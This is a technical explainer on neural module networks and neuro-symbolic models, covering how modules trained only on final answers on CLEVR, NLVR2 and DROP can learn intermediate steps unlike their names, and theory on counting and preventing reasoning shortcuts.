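# Unfaithful intermediate steps in neural module networks and discrete-reasoning question answering

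## What is a neural module network, and when are its steps faithful?

A neural module network is a model that answers a question by writing and running a small program. One part of the model, the parser, turns the question into the program. Each step of the program calls a module, a trained neural component with one intended job, such as finding objects of a certain kind, keeping those of a certain colour, or counting them. Each module passes its output to the next, and the last one produces the answer. Researchers adopted the design largely because people can read the program and inspect each step's output, which a single large network does not allow.

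A network's steps explain its answer only to the extent that each module does what its name says. Researchers have mostly trained these networks on questions paired with final answers, and naming a module `find` does not ensure that it learns to find things. The networks often give the right answer while individual modules compute something else. The central experiments on this problem ran between 2017 and 2021, so their accuracy figures describe models from those years.

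### How a question becomes a network

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). They observed that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" both require locating a dog, so one dog-locating component could serve every question about dogs. To turn a question into a program, they ran an off-the-shelf grammatical parser, kept the words attached to the question word, and applied fixed rules to those words. "What color is the truck" became `color(truck)` and then `classify[color](attend[truck])`.

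They used five types of module. `attend` turns the image into an attention map, a grid of weights that shows where in the image something is. `re-attend` moves the weights, for instance upwards for the word "above". `combine` merges two maps. `classify` takes a map and the image and outputs a label, such as a colour. `measure` takes only a map and outputs yes, no or a number.

They trained all the modules together on images, questions and answers. They expected each module to learn its own job because the same `attend[dog]` has to work inside many different programs, and a map of the dogs is the output that helps in all of them. On SHAPES, a synthetic set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the network reached 90.6% accuracy, against 63.0% for always giving the most common answer, and the maps they printed looked as they should. But they also warned that the module names were "a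 notational convenience". The cat module was not initialised to recognise cats, and nothing in training required it to.

Later versions learned more of their behaviour in training. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, let the model choose among several candidate programs for each question, and trained the choice and the modules together from answers alone. They remark in a footnote that, unlike in formal semantics, the behaviour of the primitive functions "is itself unknown". Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, dropped the grammatical parser. Instead, a recurrent network writes the program one module at a time and, for each module, assigns a weight to each word of the question. The module receives the weighted average of the words' vectors, whereas the original modules had a fixed label such as `dog`.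 Hu and colleagues named each module for its "potential functionality" and did not restrict its behaviour during training.

### One sentence, step by step

A sentence that Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use as their running example shows what the steps are supposed to do. The sentence is "All the dogs are black", and the model must decide whether it is true of some photographs. The program is

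`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

All the dogs are black if the number of black dogs equals the number of dogs. Suppose the photographs show two dogs, only one of them black. An object detector first proposes 36 boxes per image, and most of the modules then give each box a probability between 0 and 1.

`find[dogs]` should give a probability near 1 to the boxes around both dogs and near 0 to everything else. `count` should turn that into 2. On the other branch, `filter[black]` takes the output of `find[dogs]` and multiplies each box's probability by a score for blackness, which should leave only the black dog standing, and `count` should return 1. `equal` then compares the two counts. Each count is a probability distribution over whole numbers, and the probability that they agree is

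p(equal) = Σₖ p(a = k) · p(b = k)

If nearly all the weight in *a* lies on 2 and nearly all the weight in *b* on 1, the sum is close to zero and the model answers False.

`equal` is arithmetic with no trained parameters, so it always performs the operation it is named for. `find` and `filter` do have trained parameters. Subramanian and colleagues tried several versions of `count`, from a simple sum of the probabilities to a trained network that also takes the visual features of the boxes as input.

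### CLEVR, NLVR2 and DROP

Three datasets carry most of the evidence, and they differ in how much anyone knows about the right intermediate steps.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million generated questions, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Each scene holds three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The generator produces a program with each question and gets the answer by running the program on a record of the objects in the scene. Every question therefore has a gold program, one that people or their rules have marked as correct, and anyone with the scene record can compute what each step should return. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. To discourage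 models from relying on similar cues, Johnson and colleagues balanced the answers within each family of questions.

NLVR2 replaces the rendered scenes with web photographs and the generated questions with sentences written by people. The model must judge whether a sentence, such as "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction," is true of a pair of photographs. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, showed each writer four pairs of similar photographs and asked for a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. Most sentences therefore occur with both labels, and the label cannot be inferred from the wording alone. The set has 107,292 examples and 29,680 distinct sentences. It came without programs, but Subramanian and colleagues later generated gold programs for 26,311 training examples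 from step-by-step decompositions that crowd workers had written. Each label is a single true or false, which is very little information for training a chain of five or ten modules.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them history passages and summaries of American football games. Answering the questions takes arithmetic, counting or sorting. For example, in one paragraph a painting sells for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the answer is the difference, 4,300,000. In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% needed subtraction, 16.5% counting and 11.7% sorting, and some needed several operations. To keep the questions hard, Dua and colleagues ran an existing reading-comprehension model in the background and accepted only questions that it got wrong. About two thirds of the training answers are numbers. The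 question writers gave answers without derivations, so a training example may have the answer 10 but no record of which numbers in the paragraph produced it.

### Modules for text

Photographs come with boxes to point at, and a paragraph does not. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, adapted the design to DROP by letting modules point at words. Their main example is "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", with the program `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`. An attention map is now a set of weights over the words of the paragraph, and the modules have these jobs:

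| Module | Input | Output | Intended job in a football report |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | weights on question words | weights on paragraph words | locate every mention of a field goal |
| `filter` | weights on question words and on paragraph words | weights on paragraph words | keep the field goals of the second quarter |
| `relocate` | weights on question words and on paragraph words | weights on paragraph words | move from a field goal to the player who kicked it |
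| `find-num` | weights on paragraph words | weights on numbers | read off the number that belongs to each mention |
| `find-max-num` | weights on paragraph words | weights on paragraph words | keep the mention with the largest number |
| `count` | weights on paragraph words | distribution over 0 to 9 | count the separate mentions |

`find` works as a weighted sum. Write Qᵢ for the weight that the parser puts on the i-th word of the question. The module builds a table A with one row for each question word and one column for each paragraph word. Row Aᵢ is a probability distribution over the paragraph, with more weight on the words most similar to question word i. The output is

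P = Σᵢ Qᵢ · Aᵢ

If the parser puts half its weight on "field" and half on "goal", P is the average of those two rows. The similarity score comes from a single trained vector applied to the vectors of the two words, so nearly everything `find` can pick up is already in the word vectors it receives.

`find-num` uses the same kind of table to map paragraph words to the numbers in the paragraph, then adds the weights of equal numbers. If the paragraph contains the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 4, with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 0.5 for the value 2, 0.3 for 3 and 0.2 for 4.

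`find-max-num` has to pick the largest number from such a distribution, and it has to do so smoothly, because training by gradients needs small changes in the input to produce small changes in the output. Gupta and colleagues imagine drawing a sample of n numbers from the distribution and ask how likely each value is to be the largest in the sample. With the values in increasing order, the value vⱼ is the largest exactly when all n draws are at most vⱼ and at least one of them equals it:

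p(max = vⱼ) = p(x ≤ vⱼ)ⁿ − p(x ≤ vⱼ₋₁)ⁿ

They set n to 3. For the values 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and so

- p(max = 2) = 0.5³ = 0.125
- p(max = 3) = 0.8³ − 0.5³ = 0.512 − 0.125 = 0.387
- p(max = 4) = 1³ − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488

The weight on 4 has risen from 0.2 to 0.488, and the weight on 2 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.125. The module passes the new weights back to the paragraph, scaling up the words that led to the 4 and scaling down the others. The result is a soft maximum, with about half of the weight still on smaller numbers. A larger sample would sharpen it (with n = 10 the value 4 would get 0.893), but it would also amplify any weight that an earlier step had put on an irrelevant large number. The formula has no trainable parameters, so the accuracy of `find-max-num` is limited by the mentions and numbers it receives.

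### What the labels cover

In answer-only training, the final answer is the only label. In the text model, the parser proposes its most probable programs, the modules run each one, and training raises the probability of the right answer summed over those programs. The parser and the modules both learn from this signal alone. Gupta and colleagues describe how this can fail when both start untrained. If the parser proposes `relocate(find())` for the question about the longest field goal, training pushes those two modules to produce the right player without any step that compares lengths. The badly trained modules then give the parser misleading feedback on its next attempt.

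Program supervision adds labels for which modules to run and in what order. Hu and colleagues first trained their parser to imitate expert programs. Gupta and colleagues used handwritten patterns to supply programs for 2,000 of their 20,000 training questions, such as `find-num(find-max-num(find()))` for "how many yards was the longest touchdown". For photographs, Subramanian and colleagues ran the gold programs directly, without a parser. These labels don't specify what a module should return. A gold program specifies that `find` runs on the word "dogs", but the model has to learn in training which boxes to return. Labels for the boxes, or for the numbers that `find-num` should return, are called module-output supervision and take far more work to collect. Gupta and colleagues used rules to produce rough ones for 1,000 questions.

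Word vectors can also give a module information from outside the few words it is meant to work from. Most of these models start from contextual representations, vectors that describe a word together with the words around it. BERT, a pretrained language model, produces them for text, and LXMERT does the same for a sentence and the boxes in an image. Gupta and colleagues feed BERT the question and the paragraph as one joined text, so the vector for "touchdown" in the paragraph can already contain information about the word "longest" in the question. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of `filter[red](find[car])`. Even when `find` receives only the vector for "car", that vector may also express "red", and `find` may then learn to return only red cars.

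### Why an attention map looks like an explanation

Most modules output attention maps, which are easy to display by laying the weights over the photograph or highlighting words in the paragraph. The resulting picture seems to show what the model used. Researchers had been reading the attention weights of ordinary language models this way for years when Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*.

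In one of their examples, a model correctly rates a film review as almost certainly negative, with a score of 0.01. The attention falls on the word "waste", which looks like a good reason for the score. They then constructed a different set of weights that falls on other words, such as "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights moved the score by a median of only 0.006. Across their classification and question-answering tasks, the weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered, though the agreement depended on the model. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 for a recurrent network, which mixes each word with its neighbours before attention is applied, and about 0.65 for a simpler model that keeps the words separate. This fits the worry about contextual representations. If the vector at the position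 of "waste" also describes other words in the sentence, a high weight there need not mean that the word "waste" mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had varied the attention weights separately from the parameters that compute them, letting each weight take any value. The resulting alternative attention maps might therefore be ones that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to look for alternatives, and concluded that the earlier work does not rule out attention as a useful aid to interpretation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments.

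In the film-review model, the attention map only weights a set of vectors, and the classifier works from their average. In the neural module network of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, `count` and `exist` receive only the attention map, so the image can affect their answer only through the map. `describe` and `compare` also take the image features as input, as does the most flexible `count` of Subramanian and colleagues. How much a displayed map explains therefore depends on which module receives it.

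### Faithfulness, and three claims that it runs together

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An interpretation can have either property without the other, and they regard plausible but unfaithful ones as the most dangerous, for example when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They also warn against trusting a model because its design is supposed to be interpretable, since that claim needs to be checked like any other. The warning applies well to neural module networks, because their designers give the modules plausible names.

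For such a network, the explanation consists of the program and the outputs of its modules. Someone who calls this explanation faithful is making three claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

One condition is that the program is right for the question. Gupta and colleagues report that for "How many touchdown passes did Tom Brady throw in the season?" their model produced `count(find)`, although the paragraph stated the total. Even if every module had worked perfectly, the answer would still have been wrong. This is a parser failure, which Subramanian and colleagues exclude from their measurements by supplying the gold program whenever they score modules.

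Each module should also do the job in its name. For example, the program `find-num(find-max-num(find()))` can be used to get the longest field goal. If `find` marks only the longest one, `find-max-num` receives a single candidate and returns it unchanged. The answer is correct, but `find` has done the comparison that `find-max-num` was supposed to do. Subramanian and colleagues use the term module-wise faithfulness for modules doing their intended jobs, and judge it by how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from the program.

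The remaining claim is that the answer depends on the module outputs. The original 2015 network shows how this can fail. Andreas and colleagues averaged the modules' prediction with that of a recurrent network that read only the question, partly because "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear whatever the image shows. On a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7% and the combination scored 54.8%. The modules' attention maps could therefore be accurate for a given question and still have little effect on the combined model's answer. A direct test is to change a module's output and see whether the answer changes. Jain and Wallace did something similar with attention.

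Each of the three can hold to a degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing is unproductive, because an interpretation only approximates what the model does. The two will always differ on some input, so a counterexample proves little. They propose asking how faithful an interpretation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. Subramanian and colleagues offer their module scores as an example of this graded approach.

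The two papers also differ on whether to judge faithfulness by human gold labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against it, because such labels record what people think a model should do and so push the evaluation back towards plausibility. Module-wise scores rely on these labels. The advice applies less strongly when the explanation consists of module names. A reader of `find[dogs]` predicts the output from the name, so an output that differs from the prediction makes the program a misleading account, whatever the cause. However, the score doesn't separate two kinds of error. A `find` that looks for safety pins and misses a small one lowers the score in the same way as a `find` that does the work of `filter`, though only the second is performing another module's function.

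## How can a step be wrong when the answer is right?

When a network is trained only on answers, any division of work among its modules that produces the right answer earns a low loss, whether or not the modules do what their names describe. One module can do another's work because the word vectors carry too much information, because a later module is too flexible, or because the program lacks a module it needs. The work can also happen entirely outside the program's steps, when the network contains a module that answers in one go or when no program can express the question.

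### Work that moves from one module to another

Suppose the program `filter[red](find[car])` is run on a photograph with a red car and a blue one. As designed, `find` gives the boxes around both cars a probability of 1, `filter` scores them 1 and 0 for redness, and the products are 1 and 0. But if the vector for "car" also expresses "red", `find` can return 1 and 0 itself and `filter` can score every box 1. The products are the same, so the answer and the loss are too. In a sentence that mentions cars of no particular colour, the same `find` may well mark both cars, so whether it works as designed depends on the words around "car".

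The leak can also make a module's output wrong. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the photograph, presumably because the sentence contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas was eating. When the researchers blanked out the other words before computing the vector, the module selected the right boxes.

Later modules can compensate for such errors. Subramanian and colleagues trained a basic network that correctly answered False for the sentence "All the dogs are black", although `find[dogs]` had missed one of the two dogs. The program compares two counts, both computed from the same `find[dogs]` output. If `filter` had passed its input on unchanged and `count` had summed it, the counts would have matched and the answer would have been True, so a module after `find` must have made the counts differ.

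A flexible `count` is well placed to do that. The most flexible one that Subramanian and colleagues tried, modelled on the design of Hu and colleagues, computes

count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σᵢ pᵢ · vᵢ)))

where pᵢ is the probability of box i, vᵢ is its vector of visual features, FF₁ and FF₂ are trained layers, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. This is an odd way to count. If three boxes had identical vectors, the sum would be three times as large as for one box, and LayerNorm removes most differences in overall size. Much of the information about the number therefore has to come from the contents of the vectors. LXMERT has already mixed each box's vector with those of the other boxes and with the sentence, so the contents may well be enough. In one printed example `find` gave most boxes meaningless probabilities and `count` still returned the correct value, three. Once `count` gets the number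 right by itself, the label gives `find` and `filter` hardly any reason to change.

A module can also take on a job when the program has no separate module for it. Subramanian and colleagues trained a version of the text network without its sorting and comparison modules. In this version, the program `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, so the network can only answer a question about the longest touchdown if `find` returns that touchdown and leaves out the rest. In a report of a Washington Redskins game, this version's `find[touchdown run]` missed a 2-yard run.

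Including a module doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, trained a text network that had both `find-max-num` and `find-min-num` on questions with gold programs. For questions about the longest or shortest field goal, `find` selected only that field goal. BERT encoded the word "longest" together with the passage, so the network could make the comparison inside its word vectors. This made the network worse at counting questions, which need `find` to return every field goal.

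### Work that leaves the program

When the network has to choose its own program, training maximises

J = Σ_z p(y* | z) · p(z | q)

Here z runs over the parser's most probable programs for the question q, p(z | q) is the probability the parser gives a program, and p(y* | z) is the probability that running it gives the labelled answer y*. Each program affects the update in proportion to its term in the sum.

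Subramanian and colleagues used this objective with an extra module, `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the word vectors of the paragraph. They included it because some DROP questions need reasoning that the other modules cannot express. Suppose the parser gives `extract-answer` and a properly composed program a probability of 0.5 each, and they produce the right answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. The products are 0.40 and 0.05, so `extract-answer` receives eight times as much of the training signal. The parser then chooses it more often, and the modules in the composed program get less training. This also harms performance on questions that use the composed modules, because all the modules share one text encoder, and `extract-answer` trains that encoder to do the whole reasoning internally. Removing `extract-answer` made the other modules more faithful but lowered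 the answer scores.

Leaving a module out creates a different problem, because the remaining modules must then handle questions they were not built for. The 2019 text network of Gupta and colleagues could subtract dates but had no module for subtracting other numbers. Suppose a game report has two field goals, of 40 and 36 yards, and the question asks how many yards longer the longer one was. The program `count(find())` can produce the correct answer, 4, but only if `find` marks four separate places in the report. Training would reward it for marking two things besides the field goals, perhaps touchdowns. If the answer were 15, `count` could not produce it, because it stops at 9, and unless the number 15 happened to be in the report, the network would learn almost nothing from the question. Questions with small answers therefore do the most harm. Gupta and colleagues limited their experiments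 to about 21,800 DROP questions, selected by their opening words as ones the modules could handle.

A wrong program can also corrupt modules on questions that the right program could answer, as Gupta and colleagues describe for `relocate(find())` and the question about the longest field goal. The error can grow during training, as some invented figures illustrate. At the start, when all modules are poor, the two-step program gives the right player with probability 0.3, and the intended four-step program, which accumulates more errors, with probability 0.1. If the parser gives the programs equal weight, their terms in J are 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3 to 1. After some training on this signal, `relocate` and `find` might go straight to the right player with probability 0.6, and the parser might give their program a weight of 0.7. If the four-step program has not improved, the terms are now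 0.42 and 0.03, a ratio of 14 to 1.

Other questions use the same `find` module, so the fault affects them too. The parser also keeps only its most probable programs for each question, and the intended program gets no training signal if it drops off that list. The risk is greater for DROP than for CLEVR, whose questions come from a small fixed grammar that makes the right program easier to learn. Models that answer DROP questions with equations face a similar ambiguity, because a wrong equation can give the right number.

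### Counting the steps that fit the answers

Even when the program is right, different outputs from one of its steps can lead to the right answer. For example, a game report mentions three field goals, of 22, 37 and 40 yards. We assume here that `find` returns one of the seven non-empty subsets of these field goals, and that every later module works perfectly.

The answer to "How long was the longest field goal?" is 40, and four of the seven subsets give it because they contain the 40-yard kick. The shortest field goal was 22 yards, so a `find` that gives the right answer for both the longest and the shortest must return both kicks. Only two subsets contain both, the pair itself and the full set of three. "How many field goals were there?" has the answer 3, which rules out the pair and leaves only the correct set.

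This works because one `find` output has to satisfy all three questions, and contextual representations remove that requirement. Gupta and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper that `find[field goal]` receives the vectors BERT computed for those words within a particular question, so the same words give the module different inputs in different questions. If `find` may return a different subset for each question, four subsets give the right answer for the longest, four for the shortest and one for the count. That makes 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 combinations with all three answers right, and 15 of them contain at least one wrong step. With five field goals of different lengths, the number of combinations rises to 16 × 16 × 1 = 256.

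Even a shared `find` is safe only because the example restricts it to field goals. Suppose the report also mentions touchdowns of 25 and 30 yards, and `find` may return those too. If a set of three includes the 22-yard and 40-yard field goals, its third member can then be the 37-yard field goal or either touchdown, so three sets fit all the answers.

If the later modules were exact, training would have no reason to prefer one of the 16 combinations over another. The actual modules are soft, and they do favour some. With equal weights on all three field goals, the `find-max-num` of the 2019 network, which imagines drawing three samples, gives 40 yards a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. With all the weight on the 40-yard kick, it gives 1. The `count` module of the same network spreads its answer around an estimate ĉ, with p(c) proportional to exp(−(c − ĉ)²/2v²) and v = 0.5. A perfect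 estimate of 3 therefore gives the answer 3 a probability of about 0.79, and an estimate of 2 gives it about 0.11. For the three questions, this works out as follows:

| What `find` returns | Longest: 40 | Shortest: 22 | Count: 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three field goals for every question | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| The 22 and the 40 for every question | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
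| Only the 40 for the longest, only the 22 for the shortest, all three for the count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Answer-only training raises this product, so it favors the last row over the first by about two to one. The last row also matches what Gupta and colleagues observed in their 2021 network on questions about the longest and shortest field goal. If `find` had to return the same set every time, the last row would be impossible and the correct set would score highest of the seven.

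### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic models, which pass a neural network's output through fixed logical or arithmetic rules, can have the same problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies models in which a trained concept extractor turns the input into concepts, such as "there is a red light", and a rule turns the concepts into the answer. The training labels cover only the answers. A reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that fits the answers as well as any extractor can, but whose concepts differ from the true ones.

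In their driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that classifies every pedestrian as a red light always stops when it should, so more training data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. But an ambulance that uses the same concept extractor and may pass red lights in an emergency would drive on towards the pedestrian. Similarly, a `find` module that has learned to return only the longest field goal fails when a counting question needs all of them.

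To count shortcuts, write g for the true concepts of an example, β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and α for a complete table of what the model reports for each possible g. The number of tables that fit the answers is

N = Σ_α 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data }

The expression in braces equals 1 if the table gives the right answer for every combination of concepts that occurs in training, and 0 otherwise. The correct table, α(g) = g, always fits, so there are N − 1 shortcuts. This counts only deterministic shortcuts, where the model always reports the same concepts for the same g. In models that handle uncertainty with probabilities, any mixture of two tables that fit also fits.

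The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) considers two bits whose answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A table assigns one of four possible reports to each of the four possible inputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 tables. The inputs 00 and 11 have the same answer, so the model can report either one for each of them and still answer correctly, which gives 2² options. The same holds for 01 and 10. So 2² × 2² = 16 tables give the right answer for every input, and 15 of them are shortcuts, even though the training data contain every input. In general, a group of M concept combinations with the same answer multiplies the count by M^M. The field-goal example is one row of such a table. The true set is {22, 37, 40}, the rule is "take the largest", and four reports give the right answer.

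After training, one can sometimes repair such a model by working out what its concepts actually mean and renaming them. This works if the model has merely swapped 0 and 1, but fails if it gives the same output for inputs that need different ones. For example, a `find` that returns only the 40-yard kick has the same output for a game with one field goal and a game with three, so renaming the module cannot recover the two missing field goals.

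Experiments by Marconato and colleagues in 2023 suggest that models do learn wrong intermediate steps that still give the right answers. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on two small tasks, the parity of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For each kind of model they collected 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of those runs had learned such a shortcut. When they made the models process each bit or digit separately, the figure fell to 0% in every case.

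Processing the digits separately was no longer enough when the training data were incomplete. Another test used only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Because pairs such as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 have the same sum, a network can read even digits as odd ones and odd digits as even ones without getting any training sum wrong. One method, the semantic loss, penalises a network when its concepts and answer break the rule. It scored 99.3 out of 100 on the answers and 0.2 on the digits.

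These are toy problems, but a milder version of the gap appeared on a real driving dataset with 21 concepts. A model trained only on the driving actions scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score by about three points.

### When answers do fix the steps

The simplest way to guarantee that a model with correct answers also has correct concepts is for each answer to come from exactly one combination of concepts. With two bits C₁ and C₂, the rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a model that gets every answer right must have both bits right. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives the answer 1 for three of the four combinations, so a model may confuse those three and still answer correctly.

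Most useful questions are more like "or" than like 2C₁ + C₂. Marconato and colleagues restate a 2024 result of Yang and colleagues that measures how far a rule falls short of the ideal by the average number of concept combinations that a training answer rules out. If that average is less than all combinations but one, and the extractor is flexible enough, some extractor has no error on the answers and unlimited loss on the concepts. In the field-goal example, the answer 40 rules out three of the seven subsets, and the ideal is six. The three questions together rule out six if they all use the same `find`.

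Asking several questions about the same concepts helps because a table then has to satisfy every rule to remain in the count. The 2023 paper proves that training on several tasks with shared concepts is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules. In a test with handwritten digits, models trained with the semantic loss scored 0.0 on the digits when they learned only sums, 76.1 when they learned only products, and 99.8 when they learned both. Their answer scores were at least 99.5 in all three conditions.

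A theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), which the survey also restates, gives a general guarantee. If the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, any model that fits the answers as well as possible has learned the true concepts. The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- the true concepts contain everything that determines the answer;
- each input has exactly one correct combination of concepts, and each combination has exactly one answer;
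- the model's rule is the correct one and gives the correct answer whenever the concepts are certain;
- a mixture of two combinations with different answers never makes the model as confident as the more confident of the two alone.

The last condition prevents a model from hedging between concepts without penalty. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum.

Another result, by Wang and colleagues (2023), covers limited data, but for a narrower design in which the same network reads each of k parts of the input separately. It also requires that when all the parts have the same value, the rule gives a different answer for each value. The sum of two digits qualifies, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all differ, but the comparison of two bits doesn't, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. Under these conditions, the error on the concepts is at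 most of the order of the error on the answers raised to the power 1/k. With two digits and wrong answers on 1% of the examples, the bound on the concept error is around 10%, ignoring a constant.

The bound weakens fast as k grows. It also applies to a plain sum over the 36 boxes of an NLVR2 photograph, since the sum is 0 when no box holds a dog and 36 when every box does. But 0.01 to the power 1/36 is 0.88, so even if the count is right for 99% of the photographs, the bound barely limits which boxes `find` could have marked.

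For a given task, researchers can look for shortcuts before training anything. The number of possible concept assignments grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts, so listing them all is feasible only for small problems. The program countrss, part of the rsbench benchmark collection, instead encodes the problem as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In its example, four neural outputs stand for four digits that must satisfy some sums, and exchanging the concepts 1 and 2 leaves every sum correct. Treating shortcuts as a constraint problem makes it possible to check whether the intended assignment is the only one that works, whereas countrss estimates how many work.

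### How far this holds for module networks

The theory's negative results carry over to module networks more easily than its guarantees do. If a wrong `find` can produce every right answer under a rule with fixed steps, a module network that can represent the same rule can learn the same wrong `find`. It can also learn other wrong versions that become possible when more of the network is trainable. The guarantees depend on assumptions that often don't hold for module networks.

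One such assumption is that each module follows a fixed, correct rule. In a module network, `equal` and `find-max-num` are fixed formulas, but `filter`, `relocate` and most versions of `count` are trained. In the field-goal example, the counting question determined the output of `find` because `count` was exact. If `count` could return 3 whatever it received, `find` could return any of the seven subsets for that question, and 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 combinations would fit the three answers instead of 16. The flexible `count` for photographs comes close to doing this. The one in the text network receives only the attention weights, so it has less freedom to do so.

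The theorem about several tasks explains why the original design of Andreas and colleagues seemed promising. Their module used one fixed label for "dog" wherever the word appeared, so each additional program that used `attend[dog]` added another rule that the same concept had to satisfy. When a module reads contextual vectors instead, the input for "dog" differs slightly in each question, and the rules no longer constrain a single concept. The result that separate processing eliminated shortcuts on bits and digits also suggests that contextual vectors make shortcuts more likely, since BERT and LXMERT process everything together.

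The theory also assumes that the program is given, which is reasonable for NLVR2, where Subramanian and colleagues supplied gold programs. A network with its own parser has to learn the rule and the concepts at once, and the shortcut count doesn't describe the feedback between `relocate(find())` and its modules. Questions that no program can express violate the assumption that the true concepts determine the answer through the model's rule. With `extract-answer`, the rule is just another neural network, so it imposes no constraints.

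The theory assumes that the true concepts fit the answers as well as possible, as a shortcut does by definition. The table of field-goal probabilities shows that a soft `find-max-num` can violate this assumption. The faithful `find` scores 0.39 and the unfaithful one 0.79, so the faithful network is not an optimum, and a perfect optimiser would move away from it. Drawing ten samples instead of three would raise the probability of the 40-yard answer from 0.70 to 0.98 and nearly close the gap.

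A count of shortcuts measures how many ways training could go wrong, but training may still find the right solution. Marconato and colleagues suggest checking for shortcuts without concept labels by training several models until they all answer well, then comparing their concepts. If no shortcut exists, models that fit perfectly must agree, so disagreement suggests a shortcut. The same could be done with the `find` outputs of several module networks. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because on questions about the longest field goal, the soft maximum favours the same wrong `find` in every network, and all of them could learn it.

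## What did modules trained on CLEVR turn out to compute?

CLEVR allows a more direct check than comparing several trained networks, because running a question's program on the scene record gives the correct output of every step. For the question "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" and a scene with a small rubber cylinder, a large metal cube and a large rubber sphere, the program gives the cylinder on one branch, the cube on the other, both objects after the `or`, and the answer 2. One can then run a network's modules on the picture and compare each module's output with the correct one. Beyond computing time, this requires only some rendering to find which pixels each object covers.

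Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR for this kind of diagnosis and warned that accuracy on it is "not an end goal in itself". Still, most designers of module networks for CLEVR reported accuracy and a few pictures of the steps. Of four leading networks from 2017 and 2018, only one was published with a score of its steps against the scene record, and that score covered one type of module.

### Learning the programs and the modules together

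In Hu and colleagues' 2017 End-to-End Module Network, the parser samples a program from the distribution it has learned. Gradients cannot pass through sampling, so training raises the probability of programs that led to a low loss. This signal is nearly useless at first because the modules are untrained, and a correct program does about as badly as a wrong one.

Trained this way from answers alone, the network reached 69.0% on CLEVR, about the same as an attention network without modules (68.5%). On questions asking whether two objects share a size, colour, material or shape, it scored between 48.6% and 53.9%, about what guessing would give. On the much smaller SHAPES dataset, with 244 distinct questions, the same method reached 96.2%.

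For CLEVR, Hu and colleagues therefore wrote rules that turned the gold programs into arrangements of their own modules. Training the parser to imitate these expert programs, while the modules learned from the answers, brought the network to 78.9%. They then continued training on answers alone, which raised accuracy to 83.7%. Some question types made most of their gain in this last stage. Accuracy on colour comparisons, for example, rose from 52.5% to 82.8%. In a printed example, the expert's program had passed a map with weight on empty floor to `compare`. After the last stage, the parser had adapted the program to what the modules actually did by adding another `filter`, which removed that weight and corrected the answer.

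The evidence about the modules themselves consists of a few selected pictures. In one, a `find` module that should look for a "metallic red thing" also puts weight on the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that the network starts its search in the left half of the image because the next step will look to the right of the object. They count this in the model's favour, but it is a fault by the standard of module-wise faithfulness, since `find` should return a red metal object wherever it is in the image.

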